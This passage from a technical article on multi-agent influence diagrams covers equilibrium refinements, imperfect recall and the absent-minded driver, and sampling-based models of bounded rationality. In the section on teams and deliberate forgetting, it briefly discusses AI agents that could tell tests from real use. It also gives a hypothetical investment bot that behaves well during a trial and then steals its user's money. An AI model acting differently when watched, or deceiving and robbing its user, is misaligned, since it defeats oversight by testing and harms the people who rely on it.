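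These results describe the worst case. The road experiment was fast because each landowner has one decision with at most three parents, the road has a simple structure, and each component has only two decisions. Computation becomes hard again if a player has many decisions to coordinate, the network is densely connected, or a component is large.

Fox and colleagues say that a game has "sufficient information" if its relevance graph has no cycles, as in the story of the neighbours. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If each decision also has a limited number of parents and best responses are easy to find, one can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time. Sufficient information isn't necessary for an equilibrium without randomisation, since the hiring game lacks it but has two. If players forget things, there may be no equilibrium in decision rules, and deciding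 whether there is one is NEXPTIME-hard, so it takes at least exponential time on some games.

Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even if no node has more than five parents. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which some players represent the formula's clauses and others its variables. If one clause player chooses "false", the neighbouring ones do best to choose "false" as well, so the game always has an equilibrium where all of them do. It has a second equilibrium exactly when some assignment of values makes the formula true. An algorithm that could quickly detect a second equilibrium could therefore quickly decide whether a formula can be made true, which is a standard hard problem in logic.

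### PyCID and Gambit

When Hammond and colleagues released PyCID in 2021, there was plenty of software for game trees and strategic forms but none for MAIDs. Once a user enters the nodes, their owners and the edges, PyCID can draw the relevance graph and its components without any probabilities or utilities. The graph shows three components of two decisions each for the road game with six plots, and a single cycle for the hiring game.

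Once the user adds the numerical parameters, PyCID can search for all subgame perfect equilibria in which no player randomises. It solves the network backwards, using a modified version of Koller and Milch's algorithm. However, the search as described in 2021 starts by listing every combination of actions at the decision nodes. For a road with 34 plots and three kinds of building, there would be $3^{34}$ combinations, more than 10¹⁶, so listing them would undo much of the computational saving from splitting the network.

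For other questions, a user can pass PyCID's game-tree file to Gambit, which can look for equilibria in which players randomise, compute what players should believe at each information set, and identify strategies that are never better than some alternative. The user would pass a single-component game, like the hiring game, as a whole. If a game splits into several components, it is more efficient to pass them one at a time, entering the decision rules already found as chance probabilities.

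## Ruling out implausible equilibria in a network

A Nash equilibrium does not restrict behaviour in a decision context that never arises, even though the equilibrium can depend on that behaviour. In the hiring game's equilibrium where nobody attends university, the employer never meets a graduate. But if the employer planned to hire graduates, hard-working workers would attend.

One way to rule out implausible equilibria is to require the best action in every context, but an action's expected utility can be undefined in a context with probability zero. The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed two ways around this problem, and Hammond and colleagues adapted both from trees to networks. In subgame perfection, one looks for parts of the game that can be solved without knowing how play reached them. In trembling-hand perfection, one assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, which gives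 every context a positive probability.

### Subgames

In a game tree, a subgame is a node and everything below it, provided that no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. Konicki, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call subgame perfection a natural refinement for games of perfect information, where every decision node starts a subgame. It rules out fewer equilibria when players can't see everything that has happened. The hiring tree has no proper subgame, meaning one smaller than the whole game, because any smaller piece of the tree would split at least one of the employer's information sets.

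For a network, Hammond and colleagues start from a set of nodes $V'$ that meets two conditions:

- If $V'$ contains two nodes, it also contains every node on any directed path from one to the other.
- If $V'$ contains a decision, it also contains every node whose decision rule or table is relevant to that decision.

Relevance has the same meaning as in the test for strategic relevance, extended to the tables of chance and utility nodes. The analyst then fixes the values of all the nodes outside $V'$. If a node $v$ in the set has parents outside it, its table becomes

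$$P'(v\mid \mathbf{pa}'_v)=P(v\mid \mathbf{pa}'_v,\mathbf{y}),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}'_v$ gives the values of the parents inside the set and $\mathbf{y}$ the fixed values of those outside. Each combination of outside values makes a separate subgame. The relevance condition ensures that no rule or table outside the set can change which rules are best inside it. The path condition prevents the analyst from fixing a variable while leaving free both something that causes it and something that it causes.

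A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. In a later version, Hammond and colleagues require this only in feasible subgames, meaning those whose fixed values could arise under some strategy profile. So a subgame that begins with a non-graduate passing a final university exam no longer counts. They also prove that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists whenever no player has decisions that rely on one another in a cycle.

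### The two taxis

The example of the two taxis, in which the second sees where the first has stopped, shows the definition at work. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. Hammond and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first taxi's given first:

| | Second taxi at expensive hotel | Second taxi at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
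| First taxi at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The second taxi knows the first one's choice, and nothing else outside its control affects its payoff. Its decision and utility node therefore form a proper subgame for each of the first taxi's two choices, the expensive hotel and the cheap one. The whole game has three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises.

| First taxi | Second taxi's rule | Payoffs | Where the rule fails |
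|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Always take the other hotel | 5, 3 | Nowhere |
| Cheap | Always expensive | 3, 5 | After "expensive": gets 2 instead of 3 |
| Expensive | Always cheap | 5, 3 | After "cheap": gets 1 instead of 5 |

The second taxi's rule "always expensive" works as a threat. The first taxi gives up the better hotel because it expects the second taxi to go there, and the second taxi earns 5 instead of 3. But if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would do better to go to the cheap one, so game theorists call the threat non-credible.

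The rule "always cheap" also fails in a subgame, but the taxis still stop at the same hotels and earn the same payoffs as in the subgame perfect equilibrium. An analyst who only wants to predict the course of play can ignore the difference between the two equilibria.

The second taxi's threat is not credible only if the taxi can reconsider. If a taxi company programmed "always expensive" into its cars, made the program public and could not change it during the day, the threat would be credible. The network should then include the programming as an earlier decision that the first taxi observes, since a subgame can only reflect commitments that are in the graph.

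The credibility of threats matters most in models of deterrence. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) gives a state and its adversary one decision node and one utility node each. It uses Hammond and colleagues' subgame perfection so that neither side's strategy depends on a threat it would not carry out.

### Subgames that the tree lacks

In games of perfect information, the subgames of the network match those of the tree one for one. With hidden information, the network can have more. An example in the appendix to Hammond and colleagues' paper has one chance variable and two decisions by different players. The player who moves second doesn't observe the chance variable, so the tree has no proper subgames, but the network has four. That player doesn't need to know the chance variable to choose well, so the second decision and its utility node form a subgame. The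 first decision doesn't rely on the second, so one can solve it without including what comes after, whereas a subgame of a tree always runs to the end of the game.

A variant of the hiring game from Hammond and colleagues shows how this affects the equilibria. In this variant, the employer cares about the worker's degree but not their temperament. For example, the employer might get 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone, while the worker's payoffs stay the same. The tree keeps the same shape, so it still has no proper subgames. In the network, however, no edge runs from Type to the employer's utility, so Hiring and that utility node now form a subgame for each value of Attendance.

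Nobody attending and the employer rejecting everybody is still a Nash equilibrium. It is subgame perfect in the tree, because the only subgame there is the whole game, but not in the network, because an employer who meets a graduate gets 3 by hiring and 0 by rejecting. In the network's only subgame perfect equilibrium, hard-working workers attend and the employer hires only graduates.

Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame of a tree has an equivalent in the corresponding network. A subgame perfect equilibrium of the network is therefore always subgame perfect in the tree, but the reverse is not always true, as this variant shows.

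### A gain or an artefact?

Hammond and colleagues consider the extra strictness useful because it rules out behaviour that seems irrational but that no subgame of the tree covers. They are clearly right in the variant, because a graduate is worth 3 to the employer whatever their type, so no belief about the type could justify a rejection.

Yet the result depends on how the analyst draws the graph. Converting the variant's tree back into a network adds an unnecessary edge from Type to the employer's utility. The payoffs stay the same, but the relevance test uses only the edges, so both the table for Type and the worker's rule now count as relevant to Hiring. The proper subgames disappear, and the equilibrium in which nobody attends is no longer ruled out. The same happens if the analyst doesn't group the tree's information sets, because the employer's separate decisions then have no information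 edge from the worker's choice.

Failing in a feasible subgame is stronger evidence against an equilibrium than passing is in its favor. A missing edge represents a claim about the payoffs or probabilities, which analysts can check against the tables. If the claim is true, they have good reason to reject an equilibrium that fails in a feasible subgame. An equilibrium that passes, however, may do so only because an unnecessary edge hides the subgame in which it would fail. Analysts should therefore delete unnecessary edges before looking for subgames, and should give little weight to a pass when the network has few subgames.

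### Trembling hands

When decisions rely on each other in a circle, subgame perfection can't examine them separately. Trembling-hand perfection can still apply. For every decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ and action $d$, choose a small minimum probability $\epsilon_d^{\mathbf{pa}_D}>0$, and require

$$\pi_D(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\ge\epsilon_d^{\mathbf{pa}_D}.$$

In a perturbed game, each player chooses the best decision rule available but must give every action at least a minimum positive probability. A profile $\pi$ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero, and a Nash equilibrium $\pi_k$ of each, such that $\pi_k$ approaches $\pi$. One such sequence is enough, so the condition doesn't have to hold for every way of shrinking the minimum probabilities to zero.

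Hammond and colleagues give the example of two security agencies that decide at the same time whether to launch a cyber attack on each other. An agency that is attacked gets −2 if it also attacks and −4 if it doesn't. An agency that isn't attacked gets 0 either way. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria, and the game has no proper subgame that could be used to rule either out. But if the other side attacks by mistake with probability $\epsilon$, attacking is worth $-2\epsilon$ and holding back is worth $-4\epsilon$. Only mutual attack survives, although both agencies prefer mutual restraint. This result depends on an attacker getting exactly 0 when the other side holds back. If it got even slightly less, say −0.1, mutual restraint would survive for small enough $\epsilon$.

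Trembles can also separate equilibria that pass the subgame test. In the example of the warehouse robots, where the second sees how fast the first moves, Hammond and colleagues' numbers give these expected payoffs, with the first robot's given first:

| | Second robot patrols | Second robot doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

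Subgame perfection requires the second robot to patrol exactly when the first moves quickly. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, so moving slowly is part of one subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose the second robot fails to patrol after a quick move with probability $\epsilon$, and patrols after a slow one with probability $\epsilon'$. Moving quickly is then worth $2+2\epsilon$ to the first robot, and moving slowly is worth $2-\epsilon'$. The first robot gains from the other's mistakes only if it moves quickly, which rules out the equilibrium in which it moves slowly.

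Unlike with subgame perfection, a profile is trembling-hand perfect in the tree exactly when the matching profiles are trembling-hand perfect in the network. Trembles occur at information sets, and each information set matches a decision context. If both have the same minimum probabilities, the perturbed tree and the perturbed network are equivalent and so have the same Nash equilibria. Unnecessary edges don't change this. In the variant where the employer values the degree itself, trembles produce some graduates and hiring them is worth 3, so the equilibrium in which nobody attends is not trembling-hand perfect in the tree or in any network drawn from it.

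### The equilibrium in which nobody attends

In the original hiring game, where the employer cares about the worker's type, this equilibrium is subgame perfect in both the network and the tree. Attendance and Hiring rely on each other, so no proper subgame contains either decision.

Suppose trembles give every action the same minimum probability $\epsilon$. If both types of worker attend only by mistake, they do so equally often, so a graduate is still hard-working with probability 0.3 and hiring one is worth −0.5. Non-graduates are also hard-working with probability 0.3, so the employer rejects everybody as often as the perturbed game allows. A worker who attends then has the same small chance of a job as one who doesn't, but also pays for the degree. Everyone's behaviour is therefore a best response, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the equilibrium in which nobody attends and the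 employer rejects everybody.

Unequal trembles can make the equilibrium fail. If hard-working workers attended by mistake more than 14/9 (about 1.56) times as often as lazy ones, the employer would do better to hire graduates. But the definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, and equal trembles provide one. At a ratio of exactly 14/9, the employer is indifferent about hiring graduates, so the equilibria in which it would hire them with a probability of up to 0.2 also meet the definition.

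Adding beliefs to the definition doesn't help by itself. According to Konicki and colleagues, the most powerful refinements for games with hidden information assess a strategy profile together with the players' beliefs. Hammond and colleagues leave out such beliefs and rely on the distribution of the induced Bayesian network, which doesn't determine what players should believe in contexts with probability zero. In the hiring game, the only missing belief is the probability that a graduate is hard-working. Any value up to 0.4 justifies rejecting graduates, and nothing so far excludes a value of 0.3.

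That belief is implausible because studying leaves a lazy worker with −1 even if the employer is certain to hire them, whereas staying away would give them at least 0. A hard-working worker who studies could get 4. So if a graduate did appear, the employer would have good reason to think they were hard-working.

The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced for signalling games, turns this reasoning into a test. It compares what each type gets in equilibrium with the most that type could get from the unexpected action. Here both types get 0 in equilibrium, and only the hard-working type could gain by attending. The employer must therefore assign zero probability to a graduate being lazy, which makes hiring a graduate worth 3. Hard-working workers would then attend, so the equilibrium fails. The equilibria in which the employer hires graduates with a probability of up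 to 0.2 also fail. The equilibrium in which hard-working workers attend passes because it includes both graduates and non-graduates, so neither action is unexpected.

*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) uses a similar condition called forward induction. After an unexpected action, observers must believe that the player who took it is of a type for which the action would be optimal given some response. Attending is never optimal for a lazy worker, so this condition also excludes the equilibrium.

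Both arguments hold only if the degree costs a lazy worker more than the job is worth. If it cost 4 instead of 6, a lazy graduate who got the job would have a net gain of 1. The employer could then reasonably suspect that a graduate was lazy, and the equilibrium in which nobody attends would pass all of these tests.

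## Players who forget what they knew or did

Several earlier results, including the method of solving a network in pieces, assume that players remember what they knew and did. If players forget, a game may have no equilibrium in decision rules, and the expected utility of an action can become ambiguous.

### Perfect and sufficient recall

A network represents a player's memory with information edges. Under perfect recall, each of a player's decision nodes has edges from all of that player's earlier decision nodes and from the nodes for everything the player knew when making those earlier decisions.

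In a game tree, perfect recall means that every node in a player's information set follows the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into separate requirements: players remember their own actions, keep whatever information they once had, and can tell the past from the present and the future.

Analysts often don't need perfect recall. Suppose the employer fills two unrelated jobs in successive years and has forgotten the first applicant by the time the second one applies. Forgetting violates perfect recall but doesn't make the second decision worse, because nothing about the first applicant helps with it. A weaker condition, sufficient recall, allows this, requiring only that the relevance graph, restricted to the player's own decisions, has no cycle.

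In the story of the two neighbours, Alice would lack even sufficient recall if she forgot whether she had poisoned the tree. Her best rule for building the patio would depend on how likely she was to have used the poison, and her best rule for using the poison depends on whether she will build. If every player has sufficient recall, the network has a Nash equilibrium in decision rules, by the existence result of Hammond and colleagues.

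### Forgetting a choice and forgetting whether one has chosen

Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful player no longer remembers an observation or the outcome of an earlier choice, but still knows which decision they are facing. An absent-minded player can't tell whether they have already made the decision.

In one game, a player chooses left or right twice and gets a utility of 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 otherwise. Without an edge from the first choice to the second, the graph has two decision nodes and a utility node, and it looks the same whether the player is forgetful or absent-minded. But a forgetful player can plan to go right first and left second, while an absent-minded player has to use one rule for both choices. A mechanised graph shows this difference by adding a node for each decision rule. The forgetful player has two rule nodes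 with one arrow each, and the absent-minded player has one rule node with two arrows. Each arrow stands for a separate random draw from the rule.

Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and have the same possible contexts. Perfect recall prevents a player's decisions from sharing a rule, because the later one always has more parents. In a game tree, an absent-minded player has an information set that contains two nodes on the same path. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes absent-mindedness by assuming, roughly, that players always know how many actions have been played, though they can still forget other things.

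### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads to his home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

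If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability $p$ at each exit. He gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so he expects

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p=2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3.

The network has a decision node for each exit, no information edges, and a utility node with both decisions as parents. The driver uses the same rule $\sigma$ at both exits, and the joint distribution of his decisions is $\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)$. If he leaves at the first exit, the second decision still has a value but has no effect. The two draws must be independent, because if he tossed one coin in the bar and followed it at both exits, he would either leave at the first or pass both, and never get home.

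Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that a lone decision-maker can gain from randomising only if they are absent-minded. For anyone else, each course of play uses each probability in a rule at most once, so the expected utility is linear in the probabilities for each context. The player therefore loses nothing by choosing the best action with certainty. The driver's expected utility contains $p^2$ because he uses the same probability twice.

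### What is it worth to continue?

When the driver reaches an exit, he might try to compute the conditional expected utility of continuing. In earlier calculations, a player's own rule cancelled out because it governed only the decision in question. The driver's rule also governs the other exit, so the factor for that exit stays in the calculation. He must therefore decide how likely he is to be at each exit, and whether changing his mind now would also change what he does at the other.

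Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study two consistent ways of answering these questions. The first uses causal decision theory, so the driver assumes that his choice affects only the exit where he is now. He forms his beliefs by counting visits to exits. Every trip includes a visit to the first exit and a share $p$ of trips includes one to the second, so he is at the first with probability $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.6 under the best plan. From the first exit, continuing once and then following the plan is worth $4-3p=2$. The two actions are therefore worth

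$$\text{continue: }0.6\times 2+0.4\times 1=1.6,\qquad \text{exit: }0.6\times 0+0.4\times 4=1.6.$$

He has no reason to depart from his plan.

The second way uses evidential decision theory. The driver treats what he decides now as evidence of what he decides at the other exit, so he evaluates any new rule as applying to both. He forms his beliefs by counting each whole trip once. Every trip reaches an exit, so he learns nothing new by arriving at one. Continuing with probability $q$ has an expected payoff of $4q-3q^2$, as it did in the bar, and $q = 2/3$ is again best.

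Piccione and Rubinstein found a paradox by combining the visit-counting beliefs of the first approach with the control over both exits of the second. The driver then maximises

$$0.6\,(4q-3q^2)+0.4\,(4-3q),$$

which is highest at $q=1/3$. He would abandon the plan he made in the bar although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect. The only plan that survives this kind of reconsideration continues with probability 4/9 and earns 32/27, or about 1.19.

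Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox, because at one exit the driver can determine only what he does there. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances later. Their objection to the causal assumption is fair, but it doesn't restore the paradox, since a driver who accepts it can count trips rather than visits and keep to the plan. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out one odd consequence of counting visits. The driver values the game at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, so once on the road he would refuse an offer he thought fair before setting out.

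The two approaches agree about the driver but disagree about the left-right game. If an absent-minded player follows the rule "always left", the payoff is 1. On the causal view, the player should keep going left, because going right just once would reduce the payoff to 0. On the evidential view, the player should switch to right, because going right now means going right both times, which pays 2. Tewolde and colleagues show that every optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if nobody is absent-minded, so for a player who is forgetful but not absent-minded, "always left" is an equilibrium under either theory even though "always right" pays more.

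### Matching pennies without an equilibrium

Forgetting causes more serious trouble when there is an opponent. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob play matching pennies. Each chooses heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if the choices match and loses 1 to him if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he forfeits and loses 1.

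Suppose there were an equilibrium in decision rules. Alice can't be playing one side for certain, because Bob would choose the other side twice and she would then want to switch. She must be randomising, which is worthwhile only if Bob is as likely to play heads twice as tails twice. If he chooses heads with probability $p$ in advance and $q$ on the day, this means

$$pq=(1-p)(1-q),\qquad\text{so } p+q=1.$$

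His choices then agree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. When they agree he breaks even on average, and when they disagree he loses 1, so his expected payoff is at most −0.5. But he could expect at least 0 by choosing, both times, the side Alice plays less often. His rules are therefore not a best response, so there is no equilibrium.

In the second example, Bob is absent-minded. His coin starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over, but if he sees heads he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again. If he keeps heads and then turns the coin over, he pays Alice a penalty of 2. As in the first example, she will randomise only if he does, but randomising sometimes makes him incur the penalty. He would do better with a deterministic rule, which always avoids it.

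The usual proof that equilibria exist requires that any blend of two best responses is also a best response. If Alice tosses a fair coin, "heads twice" and "tails twice" are both best responses for the forgetful Bob. The blend halfway between them is a pair of independent fair coin tosses, which disagree half the time, so it is not a best response. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. With independent rules, Bob can guarantee only −0.5, while Alice can hold him only to 0, so their game has no equilibrium.

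### Choosing a whole plan at the start

Bob can solve his problem with a mixed strategy, by tossing one coin before the game and using the result to decide whether to play heads twice or tails twice. If Alice also tosses a fair coin, neither player can improve on an expected payoff of 0. Every network with finitely many values has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Fox and colleagues represent a mixed strategy by adding a decision node that has no parents and has an edge to each of the player's decisions. The node's value is the plan, which the player follows at the later decisions. A "behavioural mixture" is more general, because the player randomises at the start and may do so again at each decision.

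Mixed strategies have two drawbacks. A player with one yes-or-no decision and 20 yes-or-no observations has 2²⁰ contexts, so an ordinary rule needs about a million probabilities, while a mixed strategy may need one for each of $2^{2^{20}}$ plans. Bob must also be able to remember the result of the coin toss, although he can't remember what he submitted. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies from their 2024 analysis because such strategies amount to a form of memory.

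Absent-minded players can do worse with mixed strategies than with rules that randomise separately at each decision. The driver's expected payoff is at most 1 from any mixture of "always exit" and "always continue", but can reach 4/3 if the driver randomises at each exit. An equilibrium in mixed strategies only ensures that no other mixed strategy would do better.

### Advice from a mediator

In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a plan for every player from a known distribution $\kappa$ and privately tells each player their own part. No player may gain by disobeying. For every player $i$, every recommended plan $s^i$ and every alternative $\hat s^i$,

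$$\sum_{s^{-i}}\kappa(s^i,s^{-i})\,\big[U^i(s^i,s^{-i})-U^i(\hat s^i,s^{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

In the network, the mediator is a chance node. The players' nodes remain decision nodes because the players can ignore the mediator's advice. Every mixed equilibrium is also a correlated one, so a correlated equilibrium always exists.

Fox and colleagues also define a MAID correlated equilibrium, adapted from a concept that Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges developed for game trees. The mediator advises a player on each decision only once the player is in the relevant context, and a player who disobeys gets no further advice.

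A variant of the hiring game shows the effect of the delay. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends Bob one of two free signals. If Bob rejects her, he gets 6 and she gets 0. If he hires her, he gets 10 and she gets 4 when she is hard-working, and he gets 0 and she gets 6 when she is lazy. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, Alice hears her whole plan at once, so if she is lazy she can copy the signal meant for a hard-working Alice. Bob therefore never hires her, leaving her with 0 and him with 6.

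With delayed advice, the mediator secretly picks one of the signals at random and reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working. If she is lazy, she has to guess and is right half the time. The mediator advises Bob to hire her exactly when the signal is right. In that case she is hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her gives Bob an expected payoff of 20/3, more than the 6 he gets from rejecting her. Alice's overall expected payoff is 3.5 and Bob's is 6.5, so both are better off.

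Fox and colleagues prove that one can find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the network has bounded treewidth and every player has sufficient recall. The forgetful Bob lacks sufficient recall because his two decisions rely on each other, so the guarantee doesn't cover the games in which players most need a correlated equilibrium.

### Teams and deliberate forgetting

Isbell interpreted a player with imperfect recall as an organisation whose members share a goal but can't tell each other everything. A team member who doesn't know what a colleague saw or did is in the same position as a person who has forgotten it. If members don't know whether anyone else has already acted, the team is absent-minded. Modelling the team as one player with missing edges preserves the common goal. Mixed strategies make sense under this interpretation because the members can agree on a plan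 before they separate.

The analyst still has to determine what the members can communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can see the battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery. The officer may still be able to send the order to fire. If so, the network needs a decision node for the order, with an information edge to the artillery's decision.

Some designers make software forgetful on purpose. Poker programs have discarded less important details of the past to keep the game small enough to solve. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learns about unsuitable candidates. It also discusses developers who test an AI agent in simulation before deploying it. The test is informative only if the agent can't distinguish it from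 real use, so the agent must follow the same decision rule in both settings.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, compare a player's utility with and without perfect recall. The driver would get 4 with perfect recall and gets 4/3 without it, so recall triples the driver's utility. They prove that when a lone player follows an optimal strategy, forgetting lowers the player's utility only if the game involves absent-mindedness or chance events. The left-right game has neither, and its forgetful player can still get 2 by planning to go right twice.

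In games with several players, a better memory can make every player worse off. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice can try out an investment bot before giving it her money. A bot with perfect recall would behave well during the trial and then steal the money, so Alice refuses to deal with it. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it might be caught attempting theft before it has access to any money, so it does better to cooperate. Alice can then trust it, and both profit.

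### How hard these games are to solve

Most of the following results come from 2023 and 2024 papers by Tewolde and colleagues, and some build on earlier work. All the results allow a small numerical error, because exact solutions may involve irrational probabilities.

| Solution | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete to decide whether a given payoff is achievable | May not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide |
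| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete to find, if the number of actions per context is bounded | May not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete to find | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

PLS contains problems that one can solve by improving a solution until no single change helps, though this may take very many steps. CLS contains the problems in both PLS and PPAD, and computer scientists believe it is smaller than either. Σ₂ᴾ is a level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?".

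These results take the game tree as input. Fox and colleagues' NEXPTIME-hardness result takes the network as input, which can be exponentially smaller.

Causal equilibria are the easiest to find because they involve the smallest deviations. Changing a single action affects expected utility linearly, so it is enough to compare the available actions. An evidential deviation changes every use of the rule, and its value is a polynomial that can be hard to maximise. Tewolde and colleagues show that the causal equilibria are exactly the points where no small change in the probabilities for one context raises expected utility to first order. For a driver who continues with probability $c$ and exits with probability $e$, the utility is $4ce+c^2$. At the best plan, the slopes for continuing, $4e+2c$, and for exiting, $4c$, both equal 8/3. Each slope is the earlier value of 1.6 multiplied by the expected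 number of exits visited, 5/3.

Methods that climb these slopes can therefore find causal equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested several on 61 problems. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees an optimal strategy when it finishes, but it failed to converge on trees of more than about 100,000 nodes, or 20,000 for some kinds of problem. The best methods overall were versions of regret matching, which gives more weight to actions that would have done better than the player's past choices. One version solved a simulation problem with four million nodes in about 7 minutes, while ordinary gradient descent took 45. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on more problems (98%, against 90% for that version of regret matching), but the researchers reported its best result from 27 settings, while regret matching needs no tuning.

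A causal equilibrium can be far from optimal, as "always left" shows. But on the selected problems where Gurobi finished, the faster methods also reached an optimal strategy. Some games also have a structure that makes them easier to solve. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows that a game without absent-mindedness can be transformed so that players lose information only by forgetting their own past actions. This leads to a larger class of games that can be solved in polynomial time.

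## Predicting imperfectly rational players by sampling

An engineer designing a cockpit alarm needs to know what pilots will do when it sounds. Lee and Wolpert developed their version of the network for questions like this, where Nash equilibria often predict behavior poorly. In a Nash equilibrium, every player correctly predicts the others' rules, which is plausible for people who have played together many times but not for two pilots who meet once. A game can also have several equilibria, as the hiring game does, and the definition doesn't determine which one to expect. Players in equilibrium also never choose a worse action by mistake, but the engineer wants to know how often pilots do.

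An analyst can fill the network's decision nodes with equilibrium rules or with rules from any other theory of behaviour. One alternative is quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones. Lee and Wolpert note that different theories predict best in different games, and they build their own theory from level-K reasoning and satisficing, two ideas from behavioural research.

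### Level-K reasoning and satisficing

A level-0 player follows a fixed rule specified by the analyst, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player acts as if everybody else were at level 0, a level-2 player acts as if everybody else were at level 1, and so on. These assumptions can be wrong, since a level-2 player may well be facing another level-2 player. People in experiments typically fall between levels 1 and 2. Lee and Wolpert claim only that the model predicts people's behaviour well in the aggregate, not that people consciously reason this way.

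Each level depends only on the one below, so an analyst can compute the rules in order without searching for mutual best responses. Suppose that level-0 players in the hiring game choose by tossing a fair coin. A level-1 worker expects the employer to hire half of all graduates and half of all non-graduates, so a degree is a waste of effort and the worker doesn't attend university. A level-1 employer learns nothing from a degree and rejects everybody. A level-2 worker expects to be rejected, so doesn't attend either. A level-2 employer rejects non-graduates but doesn't expect to meet a graduate, so the theory gives no rule for responding to one.

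Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Lee and Wolpert cite an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people chose from a list of sums and received the answer to their chosen sum as a cash prize. The sums were easy but took some effort, and most people stopped calculating when they found a high enough answer.

### The sampling algorithm

To combine the two ideas, the analyst specifies a level-0 rule for every decision, a "satisficing distribution" $\lambda$ over each player's actions, and two whole numbers $M$ and $M'$. A level-K player in the decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ then chooses as follows.

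1. Draw $M$ candidate actions from $\lambda$ and discard any duplicates.
2. For each candidate $d$, draw $M'$ samples of the whole network given $d$ and the context. Chance nodes follow their tables, and the other players follow their level K−1 rules.
3. Average the player's utility over the samples:
$$\hat u(d)=\frac{1}{M'}\sum_{k=1}^{M'}u_i\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

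The choice is random because the samples are random, so running the procedure many times in the same context gives a probability for each action. These probabilities make up an ordinary decision rule, which Lee and Wolpert call a level-K relaxed strategy. The rule at the player's own node cancels out, so each average is an unbiased estimate of the conditional expected utility whatever that rule is.

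$M$ and $M'$ measure the player's rationality. With $M=1$, the player takes whatever action $\lambda$ produces, regardless of $M'$. With a large $M$ and $M'=1$, the player considers nearly every action but judges each by a single imagined scenario. As both grow without limit, the player approaches a best response to the level K−1 rules, provided that $\lambda$ can produce every action. Lee and Wolpert call such a player perfectly rational, though the player may still be wrong about what the others will do.

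The procedure captures only part of Simon's idea. Simon's decision-maker stops at the first adequate option, so the length of the search depends on which options it finds first, whereas Lee and Wolpert's player always examines up to $M$ options and takes the best.

### Mistakes in the hiring game

Limited sampling can greatly change the prediction. Suppose $M=5$ and $M'=10$, and the satisficing distribution makes both actions equally likely. A level-1 worker imagines ten hiring decisions after attending university and ten after avoiding it, each with a 50% chance of being hired. A hard-working worker prefers to attend if the imagined employers hire at least three more graduates than non-graduates, which has a probability of 13%, and is indifferent if they hire exactly two more, which has a probability of 12%. All five candidate actions are also "attend" with probability 1 in 32. If indifferent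 workers toss a coin, a hard-working worker attends with probability 0.21.

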